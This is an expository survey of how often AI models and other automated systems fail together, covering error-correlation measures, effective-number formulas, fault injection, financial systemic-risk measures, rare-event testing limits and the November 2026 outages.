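Jo and colleagues applied this method to data from the same two leaderboards as Kim and colleagues. Null models that ignored question difficulty, including those of Kim and Goel and their colleagues, gave strongly positive correlations. Adding difficulty removed most of the excess, and some pairs of AI models went from strongly positive to slightly negative. Goel and colleagues had dismissed difficulty as an explanation because similarity was only slightly greater on harder questions. But their check concerned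 the trend towards similarity in more capable models, and does not show that difficulty has no effect on the overall level of agreement.

Models with little residual correlation are not necessarily independent, because the estimates of difficulty come from the models' own answers. If every model in the sample has the same blind spot, the questions it affects simply look hard. When Jo and colleagues analysed only OpenAI's models, they found almost no residual correlation, although these models probably share much of their design and training data. The correlation appeared as they added other companies' models, which could answer some of the questions that OpenAI's models got wrong.

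The researchers repeated the test with 57 small models that predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. Forty of these were random forests, which combine many decision trees. The random forests looked independent of one another until the researchers added models of other kinds. Similarity between models can therefore go undetected when a test includes only a narrow set of them.

Jo and colleagues also prove that a flexible enough null model can account for any dependence between AI models' results. With three AI models, each question produces one of eight patterns of right and wrong answers. The null model can include a separate type of question for each pattern, occurring as often as the pattern does. Each AI model is then certain to succeed or certain to fail on any given type, so no correlation remains once the type is known. For m AI models, this takes at most 2^m types.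 In practice, the researchers saw a less extreme version of this effect, as the residual correlations shrank towards zero when they allowed for more kinds of ability.

Data alone therefore cannot show how much monoculture there is. Researchers also have to decide which similarities to treat as normal, and Jo and colleagues recommend making that choice on theoretical grounds and reporting results for several null models. They still found some monoculture on Hugging Face. When they allowed for two kinds of ability, the models clustered by developer and model family, not by the subjects they were good at. They could not tell whether this was also true of Helm, which has a narrower range of models.

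Another approach is to measure difficulty without using the models. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families judge whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither. A hundred people had already labelled each of the 1,000 pairs of sentences, so Kohli used their disagreement to measure difficulty. The majority of the models was right 72% of the time, but would have been right about 94% of the time if the models had voted independently at each level of difficulty. All nine models were wrong on 51 pairs, compared with fewer than one expected if they had voted independently.

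Kohli estimates that difficulty explains only 7% of the shortfall, or about 14% with a finer scale. This is good evidence that the models have more in common than trouble with the questions people find hard. However, the shared mistakes may not all be failures of reasoning. About half of the wrong answers on those 51 pairs were "contradiction", so the models may just use that word more loosely than the people did.

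### The question behind each measure

A company that suffers a joint failure may not care what caused it. If the retailer's programs all misread a stock count of minus 5, customers wait just as long whether the cause was shared training data or a count that any program would have had trouble interpreting. Statistics that adjust for the difficulty of the input leave out failures of the second kind, even though they still delay orders.

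The cause matters when the company decides what to do next. If a case is hard for every available model, buying another maker's model won't help much, and the money is better spent on clearer data or a human check. A high residual correlation suggests that a less similar model of the same accuracy would help.

| Measure | Question it answers |
|---|---|
| Share of cases on which both fail | How often will a backup or a checker fail along with the first system? |
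| Agreement when both are wrong | How often will a joint failure look like confirmation? |
| Error consistency and CAPA | Are two models more alike than their accuracy would suggest? |
| Residual correlation | Are they more alike than ability and difficulty would suggest? |
| Effective number | How much does averaging several models help? |

The share of cases on which both systems fail depends on their error rates as well as their similarity. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, use the exact relationship. If two models fail with probabilities p and q, and ρ is the correlation between their failures, then

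P(both fail) = pq + ρ√[p(1 − p)q(1 − q)].

If two models each fail 20% of the time and ρ is 0.36, they fail together on 9.8% of cases. Switching to a less similar pair with a ρ of 0.26 lowers this to 8.2%. But if the new models each fail 23% of the time, the gain disappears.

Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 open models on true and false claims. In addition to using the models' written answers, they trained simple classifiers to read each model's verdict from its internal activity. With one type of classifier, pairing models from different families instead of the same one lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type, that share rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. When choosing a model to check another, accuracy may therefore be a more useful criterion than who made it.

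All these measures need an answer key, which companies rarely have for everyday work. Gorbett and colleagues offer a partial substitute, which is to ask each model about a claim and its opposite, such as whether 61 is smaller than 72 and whether it is larger. If two models both accept both claims, they must share a mistake, even if nobody knows which claim is false. In the worst case they report, 37% of the claims that two models accepted were false, and the contradictions alone were enough to show that at least 11% were. The check misses cases in which both models accept the false claim and reject the true one, because these look the same as correct answers.

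### The effective number

Averaging many forecasts works well if their errors cancel out. The *effective number* of forecasters is the number of independent forecasters that would give the same benefit from averaging as the correlated ones.

Suppose N forecasts have errors with the same variance σ², and any two errors have correlation ρ. The variance of their sum consists of N variances, each equal to σ², and N(N − 1) covariances, each equal to ρσ². Dividing the total by N² gives the variance of the average:

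[Nσ² + N(N − 1)ρσ²]/N² = σ²[1 + (N − 1)ρ]/N.

An average of M independent forecasts has a variance of σ²/M. The two are equal if

M = N/[1 + (N − 1)ρ].

If ρ is zero, M equals N. For any positive ρ, M approaches 1/ρ as N grows and never exceeds it.

| Forecasters | ρ = 0.1 | ρ = 0.4 | ρ = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.8 | 1.4 | 1.2 |
| 10 | 5.3 | 2.2 | 1.4 |
| 40 | 8.2 | 2.4 | 1.4 |
| No limit | 10 | 2.5 | 1.4 |

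The formula assumes that all errors have the same variance, as *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026) points out. It also misses bias that is the same on every question. If every forecaster always guesses 10 points too high, their average will be 10 points too high too, but the correlation between their errors will not show this.

*Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (Begin, Gho and colleagues, 2026) measured the effective number of independent forecasters in a simulated market. Ten copies of Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024, bought shares in the answers they predicted were correct, so the price of an answer reflected the group's confidence in it. Their errors had a correlation of 0.70, so the ten copies were worth about 1.4 independent forecasters. The market was right 67.6% of the time, no better than one copy working alone (70.2%). Markets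 of 5, 20 and 40 copies did about as well.

The copies could see the market price before they traded, so they might have influenced one another. But copies of Llama that answered separately still had a correlation of 0.59, so trading cannot explain most of the correlation. Between models from four different families, the average correlation was 0.40, at which ten forecasters would be worth 2.2 independent ones. Begin and colleagues also compared versions of the Tulu 3 family of models from before and after the training stage that teaches a model to favour the answers its trainers prefer. The correlation between copies rose from 0.56 to 0.80 in the small model and from 0.47 to 0.75 in a much larger one.

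Each question in the "prediction market" offered one true and one false answer from TruthfulQA, so the agents were not forecasting future events. TruthfulQA is a test built around popular misconceptions, and models trained on the same texts are especially likely to make the same mistakes on it. The value of 1.4 may therefore be too low for other subjects.

The measured correlation between copies of one model also depends on the null model. In the study of numerical estimates, two copies' errors were almost uncorrelated (between −0.01 and 0.03) once the researchers had subtracted the average error for each question and run. *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* (2026) likewise attributes the correlation between samples from one model to differences in the difficulty of the questions. By that standard, ten copies of a model are independent, but using ten still adds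 little to using one. If a model usually gives Sydney instead of Canberra as the capital of Australia, most of its copies will too, so a majority vote among them will be wrong.

In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026), GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and a version of Claude Sonnet estimated the probability of 568 events from the forecasting site Metaculus. The outcomes were already known. The correlations between the three companies' models ranged from 0.74 to 0.82. At the average of 0.77, three models provide about as much information as 1.2 independent ones. Excluding questions whose outcomes the models may have seen in training made almost no difference.

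Spiro calls the three models "a single oracle with noise", but the method exaggerates their similarity. It defines an error as the forecast minus the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Subtracting the same outcome from every forecast is enough to make the errors similar. If half the events happened, two people who independently picked random numbers between 40% and 60% would have errors with a correlation of about 0.99. Spiro compares the models with human forecasters, whose errors typically have correlations of 0.1 to 0.3, but that range comes from earlier research, not from forecasts on these questions.

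The outcome is probably only part of the explanation. On the same questions, the combined forecast of Metaculus users had about half the squared error of the best model, so at least some of the models' error was avoidable, unless the users had later news. All three models also overestimated how likely events were, by between 7 and 14 percentage points on average, and the correlation does not reflect this shared bias.

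### Newer models

Most of these figures come from models that companies have since replaced. Goel and colleagues tested judges from the Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 generation. Kohli's panel of nine judges was somewhat newer and included Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4o. The average correlation in that panel was 0.39, which made the nine judges equivalent to 2.2 independent ones.

*When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) found similar error correlations in a later generation of models. Among 15 models that included Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, the average correlation was 0.38 on a hard test and 0.46 on a mixture of easier ones. At a correlation of 0.38, 15 models are equivalent to about 2.4 independent ones. Pairs from the same company were only slightly more correlated than other pairs. Repeated answers from the best single model had a correlation of 0.80,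 compared with 0.42 for different models of similar accuracy. Combining answers from three of those different models gave about 2.7 percentage points more correct answers than combining three answers from the best one. Using models from different companies therefore still helps, but much less than it would if their errors were independent.

There is also some evidence that question difficulty does not fully explain the mistakes newer models share. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* tested 38 models, including GPT-5.6, and used the other models in the sample to estimate how often wrong answers should coincide on each question. It measured how similarly two models write by how well a file-compression program could shrink their answers to unrelated prompts together. Models that wrote more differently shared fewer wrong answers on all ten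 benchmarks, though the correlation was modest (−0.22). The method would treat a mistake common to all 38 models as normal, so it can detect differences between pairs but not a weakness that every model has.

Chen also proves that correlations between pairs cannot determine how often three or more models all fail. Suppose three models each fail half the time, and any two fail together a quarter of the time, as independence predicts. This can happen in two very different ways:

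- On a quarter of questions all three fail, and on each of the others exactly one fails.
- On a quarter of questions none fails, and on each of the others exactly two fail.

Every pair of models looks independent in both cases, but all three models fail together on 25% of questions in one case and never in the other. The effective number is also the same in both cases because it depends only on pairs.

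In a larger test with 67 models, including GPT-5.5, every model failed on 17 of 330 competition mathematics problems. A standard statistical model based on the correlations between pairs of models predicted about seven such problems. Seventeen is a small number, and a mistake in the answer key or the grading program would affect all the models. Chen had already regraded the results after finding that an earlier grading program unfairly marked down some wordy models.

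The format of a test can also hide joint failures. Chen gave the models 79 science questions, first as multiple choice and then without the options. At least one model got each question right when the options were given, but every model failed the same ten questions without them. If 50 models each guess at random between four options, the chance that all of them are wrong is less than one in a million, so multiple-choice tests make it look as though some model can always answer. The leaderboards that Kim, Goel, Jo and their colleagues used have this weakness. Open questions have an advantage, though, because they allow many more wrong answers. If the models that fail give different wrong answers, the right answer can win a vote with less than half the votes, and users can tell from the disagreement that something is wrong.

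## Measuring dependence between systems in operation

Testing two AI models on the same questions can underestimate how often they fail together in operation, because the testers give each model a correct question and a working computer. In operation, both models may read the same stock count, rent computers from the same supplier and receive updates in the same hour. Suppose a retailer finds that two models both fail on the same ten of 100,000 test questions, a rate of one in 10,000. If outages at the supplier also stop both models on one job in 1,000, they will fail together on about 11 jobs in 10,000.

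Tests also leave out permissions and timing. Two agents that misread the same invoice do little harm if a person has to approve the payment, but a lot if both can pay it themselves. Test questions are given one at a time, so the agents cannot overwrite each other's work. Tests can also overestimate the risk, since researchers often choose hard questions and everyday work may be easier.

In *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) point out that a program's reliability always refers to a particular environment, and that nobody at the time knew how to test a program in one environment and predict its reliability in another. Researchers therefore have to study deployed systems in operation to find out how often they fail together.

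### Mapping dependencies

The easiest first step is to list everything each system needs to work, including what its suppliers need. Any item on two systems' lists could make both fail. For example, a retailer might run its pricing software on one cloud company's machines and buy its delivery software from a separate firm. If that firm rents its machines from the same cloud company, one outage stops both programs, though the retailer couldn't find the connection in its own contracts.

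Thapa and colleagues' *SoK* on critical infrastructure lists many things an AI system can depend on, including data sources, model weights, document collections, software libraries, hardware, cloud providers and the channels that deliver updates. It recommends mapping these dependencies to defend against failures that spread between systems, along with an "AI bill of materials" that lists an AI system's components. According to the paper, operators struggle to produce one because suppliers don't reveal how their models work, operators can observe only part of their own systems, and staff use AI tools that nobody has approved or recorded. Because of these unrecorded tools, a dependency map may show two control rooms as independent even though the engineers in both ask the same chatbot for advice.

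The list of indirect suppliers also grows quickly. If every company has 20 suppliers, there are up to 400 at the second level and 8,000 at the third. Listing them is useful because many of the entries will turn out to be the same few companies.

A complete map would still not give a failure rate. Unless someone adds the information, it does not distinguish a supplier that the retailer could do without for a week from one whose absence would stop all sales within a minute. A map of Amazon's address system would have shown three programs writing to one table, but not that a slow one could overwrite a newer plan. A map would also miss flaws that programs share without having a common supplier, as when two unconnected teams both write software that treats a negative stock count as zero.

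### Injecting faults

Engineers can learn more about how failures spread by causing some on purpose. In *fault injection*, they delay a message, return an error or disable a machine, then watch what else goes wrong. But a cascade often needs several conditions at once, and a single test rarely meets them all.

The main example in *CSNAKE* (Qian, Tan and Zhang, 2026) is an outage at Amazon on 30 July 2024. During a routine upgrade, the program that manages a group of servers moved too many small pieces of data to a few of them. Those servers then sent unusually large status reports, which took so long to process that the program classed the servers as unhealthy. It removed them and moved their data to other servers, which began to send large reports too. The loop needed a certain kind of data to start and a lot of that data on each server to continue.

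Qian and colleagues' tool, CSnake, looks for the steps of such a loop separately. It runs each of a system's existing tests twice, once normally and once with an injected fault, and records any further faults that appear only in the second run. If fault A causes fault B in one test, and B causes A in another, the tool joins the two steps into a loop. Before joining them, it compares what the program was doing around the shared fault in each test, because steps that need contradictory conditions could never follow each other.

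In HBase, a widely used database, one of the loops took three tests to find:

1. CSnake slowed down the assignment of data to servers in a test with many new tables. Some assignments then failed with an error.
2. It injected that error into a test with three servers. The program that balances the load needs at least three working servers, so it stopped working.
3. It made the load balancer report a failure in a longer test. The database kept retrying its assignments, which adds to the load that caused the delay in the first place.

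No single test in HBase's collection met all the conditions for this loop.

Qian and colleagues found 15 previously unknown loops in five systems, counting two versions of one storage system separately. Developers have confirmed five of the loops and fixed two. Injecting a single fault and checking whether it led to the same fault again would have missed 11 of the 15. Two existing tools that test systems by disrupting them at random found none, though each was tried on only one of the systems.

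The tool also raised many false alarms. It reported 121 groups of suspected loops, of which 17 were real, including two that appeared in both versions of the storage system. When Qian and colleagues allowed only one injected delay per loop, the tool reported 54 groups and still found 16 of the 17 real ones. Many of the false alarms were slowdowns that the developers already knew about and accepted, so an engineer familiar with the system could dismiss them fairly easily.

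CSnake needs the system's code and a large collection of tests, so Qian and colleagues could not try it on the Amazon failure that motivated it. A loop that runs through two companies' systems would be even harder to find, because neither company has both sets of code. The results show that a loop can occur but don't measure how often the conditions for it arise.

The same method would take many more runs with AI agents, because an agent may act differently each time even without a fault. A conventional program with fixed behaviour might need only one ordinary run and one with an injected error. If an agent makes a certain mistake in 5% of ordinary runs and 10% of runs with an injected error, researchers would need over 400 runs of each kind for an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

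### Counting incidents

An advantage of using records of past failures is that they come from real operation. Suppose that in one year a retailer's pricing system fails in 40 separate hours and its delivery system in 50, and that both fail in eight of those hours. A year has 8,760 hours, so independent failures would coincide in 40 × 50/8,760 = 0.23 hours on average. The observed eight hours is 35 times as high. The retailer could also use these records to estimate β, the share of failures with a common cause, for its own systems at between 0.16 (8/50) and 0.20 (8/40).

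But both systems may fail more often when the shop is busy. If all the failures occurred in the busiest tenth of the year, chance alone would produce about 2.3 shared hours, and the observed eight would be about 3.5 times that. As with AI models' answers to test questions, the result depends on the baseline the analyst chooses. Eight shared hours is also a small count, compatible with a long-run average anywhere between about 3.5 and 16 a year.

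Most published incident studies do not measure whether systems fail together. *Enhancing reliability in AI inference services* (2025) sorted 156 serious incidents in services that run language models into failures of infrastructure, model configuration, the software that runs the model, and operations. The people sorting them agreed closely, with a score of 0.89 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. These categories help a provider decide what to fix, but they do not show which of a customer's other systems failed at the same time.

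Much of this research also takes place inside one company. *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (2025) reviews earlier work, including studies of Microsoft Teams, Microsoft's cloud platform and 20 Microsoft online services. A provider can see every failure in its own service but not whether a customer's backup, bought from a competitor, failed in the same hour.

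### Measures from finance

Economists have a similar problem with banks, which can look safe one at a time and still fail together. They often start from a bank's *value at risk*. At the 95% level, this is the loss that the bank exceeds in only 5% of weeks. Adrian and Brunnermeier (2008), in *CoVaR*, extended the measure to the whole financial system. CoVaR is the system's value at risk when a particular bank is in distress. Subtracting the system's value at risk when that bank has a typical week gives ΔCoVaR, which measures how much worse the system's bad weeks are when the bank is in distress.

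Across large American financial companies, Adrian and Brunnermeier found only a weak link between a company's own value at risk and its ΔCoVaR. Testing automated systems separately has a similar limitation, because a system's own risk of failure may reveal little about how its failures relate to those of other systems. A company with many automated systems could calculate ΔCoVaR for them using failed requests per hour in place of financial losses.

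Applying Adrian and Brunnermeier's method to AI agents would require a long history of data. They used weekly share returns from 1971 to 2013, and even those 42 years contain only about 22 weeks in the worst 1%. AI agents have no comparable record, and companies may replace the underlying model several times a year. Share prices also reflect investors' views of many risks at once, whereas a log of failed requests covers only failures that have already happened.

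The definition needs care too. Mainik and Schaanning (2012), in *On dependence consistency of CoVaR and some other systemic risk measures*, show that the original CoVaR can fall as two banks become more dependent. Suppose both banks' losses follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1 and have a correlation of ρ. Each has a 95% value at risk of 1.645. If one bank loses exactly that amount, the other bank's expected loss is 1.645ρ and the standard deviation around it is √(1 − ρ²), so

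CoVaR = 1.645 × [ρ + √(1 − ρ²)].

The score is 1.645 when ρ is 0, rises to 2.33 when ρ is about 0.71, and falls back to 1.645 when ρ is 1. Two banks that always lose the same amount therefore get the same score as two independent ones. The score rises and then falls because a higher correlation raises the expected loss but also reduces uncertainty about it.

Mainik and Schaanning recommend using all weeks in which the first bank loses *at least* its value at risk. CoVaR then rises steadily with the correlation, from 1.645 to 2.81. Keeping the exact loss and subtracting the CoVaR for a typical week also solves the problem in this example, since the difference, ΔCoVaR, is 1.645ρ, but they argue that a single exact loss is too narrow a definition of distress. An engineer adapting the measure should likewise include every hour with at least a certain number of failures.

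Neither version identifies a cause. Adrian and Brunnermeier say that ΔCoVaR captures both losses that spread between banks and losses from holding the same assets, and that it measures a bank's contribution only "in a non-causal sense". A retailer with a high figure would not know whether to separate its systems or correct a record they all read.

Adrian and Brunnermeier also warn that risk tends to build up in calm periods, when recent losses look small, so they made a second version that forecasts ΔCoVaR from features such as a bank's size and borrowing. Its value at the end of 2006 would have predicted more than a third of the ΔCoVaR that banks showed in the financial crisis. Something similar might work for automated systems, with features such as the number of shared suppliers. But Adrian and Brunnermeier could learn which features matter from several earlier crises in their data.

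### The same correlation with different extremes

*Tail dependence* describes how two quantities behave together on the worst days, whereas an ordinary correlation covers all days, most of which are uneventful. *Testing the Gaussian Copula Hypothesis for Financial Assets Dependences* defines it as the probability that one quantity is extreme when the other is equally extreme, in the limit as "extreme" becomes rarer.

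In each of two hypothetical pairs of computer systems, the partners' daily delays have a correlation of 0.5. The first pair's delays follow a joint normal distribution, and the second pair's follow a joint Student *t* distribution with four degrees of freedom, which produces extreme values more often. The table gives the probability that one system's delay reaches a given level on a day when its partner's does.

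| How bad the day is | Independent systems | Normal, correlation 0.5 | Student *t*, correlation 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst 1% of days | 1% | 13% | 29% |
| Worst 0.1% | 0.1% | 5% | 26% |
| Worst 0.01% | 0.01% | 2% | 26% |
| Limit (tail dependence) | 0 | 0 | 25% |

The limits come from formulas in *Statistical Modeling of Spatial Extremes* (2012). Tail dependence is zero for any normal pair with a correlation below 1. For a Student *t* pair with ν degrees of freedom, it is

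2T(−√[(ν + 1)(1 − ρ)/(1 + ρ)]),

where T(x) is the probability that a single Student *t* variable with ν + 1 degrees of freedom is below x.

One can turn normally distributed delays into Student *t* delays by multiplying both systems' delays each day by the same random factor, which is usually moderate but occasionally very large. A shared database that sometimes becomes extremely slow would have roughly this effect. Even with zero correlation, the formula would give a tail dependence of about 8%, because the shared factor affects both systems on the worst days.

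The two pairs are hard to distinguish using data. In 1,000 days, each system has ten days in its worst 1%. On average, the normal pair would share 1.3 of these days and the Student *t* pair 2.9. A company that observed three shared bad days could not rule out the normal pair, which would produce three or more about 14% of the time.

A correlation calculated only from bad days can mislead, because it depends on how those days are selected. *Investigating Extreme Dependences* shows this for two jointly normal quantities with a positive correlation below 1. The correlation falls towards 0 if the analyst keeps only days when one quantity is very high, but rises towards 1 if the analyst also keeps days when that quantity is very low, even though the underlying relationship is the same. The paper also compared Disney's share price with the American stock market. On days of large market falls, the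 usual correlation was very strong, but a similar measure that uses ranks instead of amounts was not significant.

Few observations are extreme for both quantities at once, so *An extreme value approach to CoVaR estimation* (2022) assumes a mathematical form for the extremes and fits it to less extreme data. But the method works only if tail dependence exists, so a company using it would have to assume part of what it wanted to find out.

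### When joint failures are too rare to count

Many companies will have no joint failures to analyse. Suppose two systems have run 3,000 independent trials without failing together. If the true joint failure rate is p, the chance of this is (1 − p)^3,000, which drops to 5% when p is about 0.001. So the company can say with 95% confidence only that the rate is below about 0.1%. In general, n trials without a joint failure give a 95% upper bound of about 3/n, so a bound of one in a million needs about three million trials.

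If two systems each fail once in 1,000 trials, 3,000 trials are barely enough to rule out that they always fail together. If one failure in ten has a common cause, the joint failure rate is about 1 in 10,000, and the chance of seeing no joint failure in those 3,000 trials is 74%.

The UK's flight planning software had a much longer record. Before it failed in 2023, it had processed 15 million plans over five years without this failure, which gives an upper bound on the failure rate of one in five million plans. At three million plans a year, that rate would still mean an average of one failure every 20 months. Failures were therefore probably rare per plan, but the record was weak evidence that the next few years would pass without one.

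The trials also have to be independent. If 1,000 requests all read the same version of a stock count, they test only once whether the count is right. Three million requests, at 1,000 per version, therefore provide only 3,000 independent trials of the shared record. A company could process them all in an afternoon and still not learn much about how often the record will be wrong next month.

Testing would take impractically long for the most critical systems. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight. Seeing a single failure would take over a million years of testing on average, or 114 years with 10,000 copies running at once. They add that experiments cannot establish that separately written programs fail independently at such low rates, so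 engineers cannot avoid this testing by assuming independence.

Butler and Finelli found one exception, a system that receives few inputs and that testers can run much faster than real time. If a program acts once a day and each test takes a tenth of a second, the million years shrink to about 16 months. A retailer's daily ordering program might qualify, but testers would need hundreds of millions of realistic inputs, including combinations that nobody has thought of.

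Updates make high reliability harder to demonstrate. According to Littlewood and Strigini, a repair can introduce a new fault, and the only way to gain confidence in the repaired program seems to be to run it for a long time again. Testing also brings diminishing returns. In one set of data they analysed, testers increased the total testing time almost twelvefold, but the average time between failures rose less than fourfold. An AI agent whose model, instructions or tools change every few weeks may never run unchanged for long enough to support a strong claim about its reliability. The safety standard IEC 61508 recommends statistical testing, but *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* notes that the standard also recognises that demonstrating very high reliability this way is very difficult.

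Testing each step of a rare failure separately can take far fewer trials than testing for the whole failure. Suppose a retailer's two programs can fail together only if the stock record is wrong and both programs accept the wrong entry. Staff check 3,000 randomly chosen entries against the shelves and find no errors, so they can be 95% confident that the error rate is below one in 1,000. Engineers then inject 3,000 realistic errors into a copy of the system, and the two programs never both accept one, which gives the same bound for the second step. Multiplying the two bounds gives a joint failure rate below one in a million, with at least 90% confidence, after 6,000 checks instead of three million trials.

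The calculation covers only that one route to failure, and it depends on the injected errors resembling real ones. It would have missed the UK failure, in which the flight plan was valid. But it shows how three methods could be combined. A map lists the routes to failure, operating records show how often each one starts, and fault injection shows how often it leads to a joint failure.

### The outages of November 2026

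Between 11 and 17 November 2026, several large American organisations had serious computer failures. Many people suspected a common cause.

| Date | Organisation | Cause given |
|---|---|---|
| 11 or 12 November | Microsoft | Two software bugs, one of them months old, with heavy traffic and reduced server capacity |
| 13 November | Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) | A network fault, for which accounts mention a router, a flood of traffic and the replacement of old copper wire |
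| 16 November | JPMorgan Chase | An internal software bug |
| 16 November | United Airlines | An unspecified technology problem |
| 17 November | Apple | An internal update |
| 17 November | Marriott | An unspecified technical issue |
| 17 November | National Security Agency (NSA) | Problems during maintenance |

*Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani, Associated Press, 2026) reports that the government and the companies all said there was no evidence of a link or a cyberattack. *What we know about why everything seems to be breaking at once* (Washington Post, 2026) quotes the secretary of state, Marco Rubio, as saying there was "zero evidence" of a connection. The homeland security secretary said officials had told him the events were unrelated, but then added that an unnamed technology expert blamed AI.

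To see how surprising such a week is, assume that major outages are independent and occur once every two weeks on average. The chance of four or more in a given week is then

1 − e^(−0.5) × (1 + 0.5 + 0.5²/2 + 0.5³/6) = 0.18%.

That is weaker evidence of a connection than it sounds, because people would have noticed such a cluster in any week. The chance that at least one of a year's 52 weeks has four or more outages is about 9%. People would also have noticed four outages in any seven days, even if the period started on a Wednesday, as this one did. Allowing for that raises the chance to roughly 25%.

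The answer also depends heavily on what counts as a major outage. If all seven organisations in the table count, the chance of so many in a given week falls to about one in a million. But United's problem lasted only 30 minutes and affected fewer than 150 flights (Deutscher, 2026, *Recent spate of outages attributed to technical issues*). If failures that small count, the usual rate must be much higher than one every two weeks, because similar ones happen in other weeks without making national news.

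Downdetector is a website where people report problems with online services. According to *Why the internet suddenly broke all at once* (Walker, 2026), it received nearly six million American reports in the seven days to 16 November, the most in any week for a year. But it counted only three major outages in the past 30 days, compared with a typical five. Reports can rise while outages fall because the number of reports depends on how many people each outage affects, and Microsoft's outage alone cut off 450 million users from their email. If major outages occurred independently at Downdetector's typical rate, there would be about an 80% chance of at least one week in a year having four or more.

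The timing of the outages is therefore poor evidence of a link. The stated causes are stronger evidence against a direct link, because old copper wire and a bug in a bank's software have little in common. But the organisations gave these explanations within days, and each was mainly examining its own systems. A company that finds the bug behind its outage may not check whether it shares a supplier with an airline.

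### Indirect common causes

Several systems can also fail more often for the same reason without sharing a fault. In October 2026, security researchers disclosed so many serious software flaws, many of them found by AI tools, that people in the field called the month "Black October". One set affected PHP, a programming language used by websites worldwide. Organisations hurried to install repairs before attackers could use the flaws, and a hurried repair can itself cause an outage.

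The director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, blamed patching for the NSA's failure. Grantham-Philips and colleagues quote him as saying that some systems did "not come back up" after the PHP repairs. Deutscher reports that Clayton also attributed the other disruptions to patching on a larger scale. This is compatible with his statement that no attack had taken place. If all the organisations are changing their systems faster than usual, they can have outages at around the same time without one outage causing another.

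If the rush doubled the rate of major outages to one a week, the probability of four or more in a given week would be 1.9%, about ten times the original figure. A modest increase in everyone's failure rate can make clusters much more common, even if each organisation's outage has its own immediate cause.

Outside the NSA, there is little evidence that this happened in November. Microsoft began deploying its faulty network change in the summer, before the October disclosures, and did not say what the change was for. The FAA's trouble involved physical wiring. Apple blamed an update, but the reports do not connect the update with security. Liz Fong-Jones, an engineer at the software company Honeycomb, told Walker that the incidents had very little in common and that cascading failures have been happening for decades.

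A proper test would compare organisations' records of changes with their outages. If emergency repairs were responsible, outages should be more common in the days after a repair than on other days, and organisations that do not use PHP should have had no increase after the PHP alert. The test would also have to account for other work that organisations postponed or rushed because of the repairs.

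Such a test may soon matter again, because on 17 November the American cybersecurity agency urged organisations to install a patch for a serious flaw in Java, a language that most of the largest American companies use. Delaying the patch would spread the risk of outages over a longer period but also give attackers more time. Organisations could instead install it on a few machines first, provided they don't all start with the same untested assumption about what it might break.

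### The missing data and who holds it

Most of the logs needed for better estimates of joint failure already exist, but different organizations hold them. The most useful logs would show which system read which version of a record, and when. An investigator could then count how many systems acted on a wrong entry and work out whether they failed because of it. Cloud providers and the companies that run agents hold such logs, but these often omit what an agent remembers from earlier in a conversation. In *Post-Deterministic Distributed Systems*, He and Yu (2026) propose that shared systems also store the evidence, summaries and assumptions behind each agent's actions. In one failure they consider, three monitoring agents from the same model family all mistake a brief delay for broken hardware. Their proposal is a design outline that leaves much of the theory open.

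Companies have good reasons to keep these logs private. The logs contain customers' data, attackers could learn from them which systems depend on which, and a customer could use them as evidence in court after an outage.

*Near misses* would help make up for the shortage of joint failures to study. When a check stops a wrong entry before two systems act on it, the operator learns something about how often such entries appear, without harm to its customers. Usually only the operator knows about these events, and its staff may fix them without recording them. Outsiders have no reason to ask about them, and an operator that published its near misses could look less safe than a competitor that didn't.

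A register of shared suppliers would need information from both ends of each contract, because a cloud company does not know which other suppliers its customers use as backups, and the customers often do not know who supplies their suppliers. Contracts may forbid either side from disclosing the details, and a complete public register would show attackers which company to target first.

Joint tests would reveal failures that no organisation can find alone. A bank, its cloud provider and a payment company could inject the same fault into copies of their systems and follow it from one to the next. But *SoK* notes that many operators of critical infrastructure run continuously and have few opportunities to test. A joint test would require all the participants to have an opportunity at the same time. Each would also have to pay for a test that partly benefits the others. Similarly, banks have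 little reason to count the losses that their own distress causes elsewhere.

A regulator or another trusted body could overcome some of these objections by collecting the information privately and publishing only totals. For example, it might report that 60 of a country's 100 largest hospitals depend on one supplier, without naming the hospitals or the supplier. It could also give researchers the kind of figures that Nagaraj and Lee lacked for their model of agent fleets, such as how often a bad update reaches many customers at once. After a week like the one in November, it could check within days whether the affected organisations shared a supplier or a recent update.
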